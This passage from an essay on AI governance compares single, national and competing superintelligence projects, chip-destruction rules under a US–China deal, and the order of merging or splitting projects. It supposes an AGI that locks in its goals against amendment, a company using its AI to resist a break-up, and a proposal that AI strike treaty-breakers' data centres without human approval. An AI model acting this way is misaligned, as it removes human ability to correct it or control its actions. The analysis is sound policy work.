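None of these conditions depends on the goals being good. The original AGI would check whether later AIs agreed with it, and it would reject moral progress as readily as corruption. Forethought compares the result to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the US Constitution and treating their answers as final. Madison owned slaves, and the Constitution he helped write prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Americans could later abolish slavery partly because the men who made that bargain were no longer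 in charge.

Many bad arrangements have also ended when the people in charge died. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, expecting him to preserve the dictatorship. After Franco died in 1975, the new king helped dismantle it, and Spain held free elections in 1977. An AI with Franco's goals and control of the army would have prevented that transition.

Developers could protect the ability to change the arrangement by training the AI to obey the amendment rules and to stop taking orders from an interim board once the board's term ended. Enforcing that deadline would then not require the other members to be stronger than the project. But the developers would have to do this training before the deadline, while the board whose power it would end still supervised them.

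### Undoing a national victory

If a private American company won the race, the US government could begin to undo the victory by nationalising the company or breaking it up. Nationalisation would change who controlled the monopoly without ending it, while a break-up would restore some competition.

Breaking up an ordinary monopoly is slow. The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, and the company split up in January 1984. An AI company would be technically easier to divide, because the government could give copies of the weights to five new companies and divide the chips among them. The government would need legal authority, people able to run the new companies, and more power than the company it was dividing. The break-up would be impossible once the company could use its AI to resist. It would also leave all five successors in the United States.

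If the government itself had won, voters and courts would have to start undoing the arrangement, and could do so only while officials and soldiers still obeyed them. A new president could replace the people running the project without reducing the American lead over other countries.

The United States could later invite other countries to share control, but it would have little reason to. In his main proposal for Forethought, MacAskill gives the United States reasons to join a project early. Other countries would share the costs, provide talented staff and secure its supply of chips. A country that already had superintelligence would need none of this help. He also mentions that other members would help prevent too much power from gathering in one place. That benefit would remain, but a president who wanted unlimited power would see it as a drawback.

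### Competition without a brake

Competing projects are the easiest to change piece by piece. Customers can move to another supplier, staff can leave to start a rival, and a government can pay for a new developer without asking the existing ones. New developers need money, chips and methods close to the best available, so entry gets harder as training costs rise. Entry would become almost impossible if one developer's AI began improving much faster than anyone could copy it.

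Stopping every developer would be much harder than stopping one. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of obeying a call to halt, the chance that all ten would obey would be about 35%. Each government can order its own companies to stop, but a worldwide halt would need at least the United States and China to agree. The board of a joint monopoly could stop frontier training with one vote, provided the members were keeping their promise not to train elsewhere.

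Widespread capability is also hard to reverse. If dozens of companies had a model that turned out to help people make biological weapons, governments could ban it but could not be sure of finding every copy.

### Destroying chips when a deal fails

Plan A includes a way to restore the earlier balance. If the deal between the United States and China failed, both countries would destroy the chips built under it. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

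In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo described two ways the United States and China could each keep the ability to disable the other's AI chips. American chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips unless they received one from the United States. The countries could also build their new data centres abroad, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then seize or destroy the other's chips with less risk of starting a war than by firing missiles at the other's home territory.

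The rule is meant to address Tom Davidson's worry that a race would be much faster if it restarted after the deal. Developers could use the extra chips, which he compares to dry tinder in his article for Forethought, and methods that the deal had let them study but not apply.

Almost all the chips would have to be destroyed to prevent a faster race. The AI Futures Project estimates a fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in chips. At that rate, multiplying the chips by C would multiply the speed of an intelligence explosion by about C^0.7. The table shows how much faster an explosion would be than with the original stock of chips, if that stock had grown 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040.

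| Share of new chips destroyed | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 times | 625 times |
| 90% | 5 times | 125 times |
| 99% | 1.6 times | 25 times |
| 99.9% | 1.1 times | 5 times |

The largest figures are probably too high, because some experiments take days or weeks no matter how many chips a developer has. But the table also leaves out better software, which would make the new race faster.

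Davidson doubts that countries would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since it would then lose its own data centres. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

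China would have another reason to hesitate, because punishing American cheating would mean giving up most of its own gains. Each country would keep some chips in storage that the other could not destroy, and the ratio between the two stockpiles would match the ratio between the countries' chips before the deal. If both sides destroyed the rest, China would go from having more than half as many chips as the United States to having a tenth as many. This would restore the earlier balance, which is the purpose of the rule.

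Kokotajlo replies that destruction should be very expensive, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. He thinks a country would still do it if it believed a rival was about to conquer the world. If other countries thought the danger was smaller, they might let the United States go ahead, but by then the world would have had several more years to understand AI. This is a reasonable defence against a president who openly abandons the deal, but it is weaker against a secret intelligence explosion that lasts a week, because a government might spend most of that week deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

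He expects the public record of each data centre's research to expose cheating quickly. Davidson worries that a cheating country would tamper with the monitoring and copy its AI weights and methods elsewhere before its rival attacked. He suggests programming highly reliable AI to bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. Friedman warns that threatening data centres in this way could tempt countries to strike first, even if people made the decisions.

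A third country at the frontier would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy those centres.

How much harm the extra chips could do depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, the chips could hardly make things worse by speeding it up. But if bottlenecks would otherwise have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the chips could do great harm. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project gives Plan A about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, or roughly 6% a year. Governments would therefore need to take failure seriously from the start.

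Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative of limiting chips and letting software improve slowly "very reasonable". He still prefers Plan A, partly because people can destroy chips but cannot "uninvent" algorithms. Extra chips would also let developers use a safer kind of AI that needed ten times as much computing power. But Plan A would also involve publishing research, so Chinese companies would keep what they had learned from American ones even if every new chip were destroyed.

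### Does the order matter?

Davidson prefers to start with software because adding chips later would be easier than removing them. The same reasoning favours starting with several projects, if governments could merge them later more easily than they could split a monopoly.

History gives this some support. In December 1917, President Wilson put America's private railroads under a single federal administration to help fight the First World War. Congress limited how long this could last, and the owners got their railroads back in March 1920. The government combined the railroads much faster than it later broke up AT&T. But it also returned the railroads fairly easily, because running them had not made the railroad administration more powerful than Congress.

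Suppose a single project would be better than several with probability p, and governments will find out which is better only after they have started. Suppose too that they would have an 80% chance of merging several projects if they needed to, but only a 20% chance of splitting one. If they start with several, they end up with the better arrangement with probability (1 − p) + 0.8p. If they start with one, the probability is p + 0.2(1 − p). Starting with one is better only if p is more than 80%.

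The result from these invented numbers depends heavily on having time to merge. If an intelligence explosion cut the chance of merging in time to 30%, starting with a single project would be better whenever p was above about 53%. A developer far ahead would also have little reason to merge.

Copying also makes part of a merger harder than a split, because a single project could give its weights to five developers in a day, but five developers could not easily prove they had deleted theirs. Governments that delayed a merger would therefore need to track chips and large training runs from the beginning. They could also agree in advance on what would trigger a merger, such as one developer's AI starting to speed up its research much more than rivals' AIs sped up theirs. MacAskill thinks it is worth designing a joint project in detail now, even if nobody wants one yet, because political opinion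 could change suddenly and leave little time to write a treaty.
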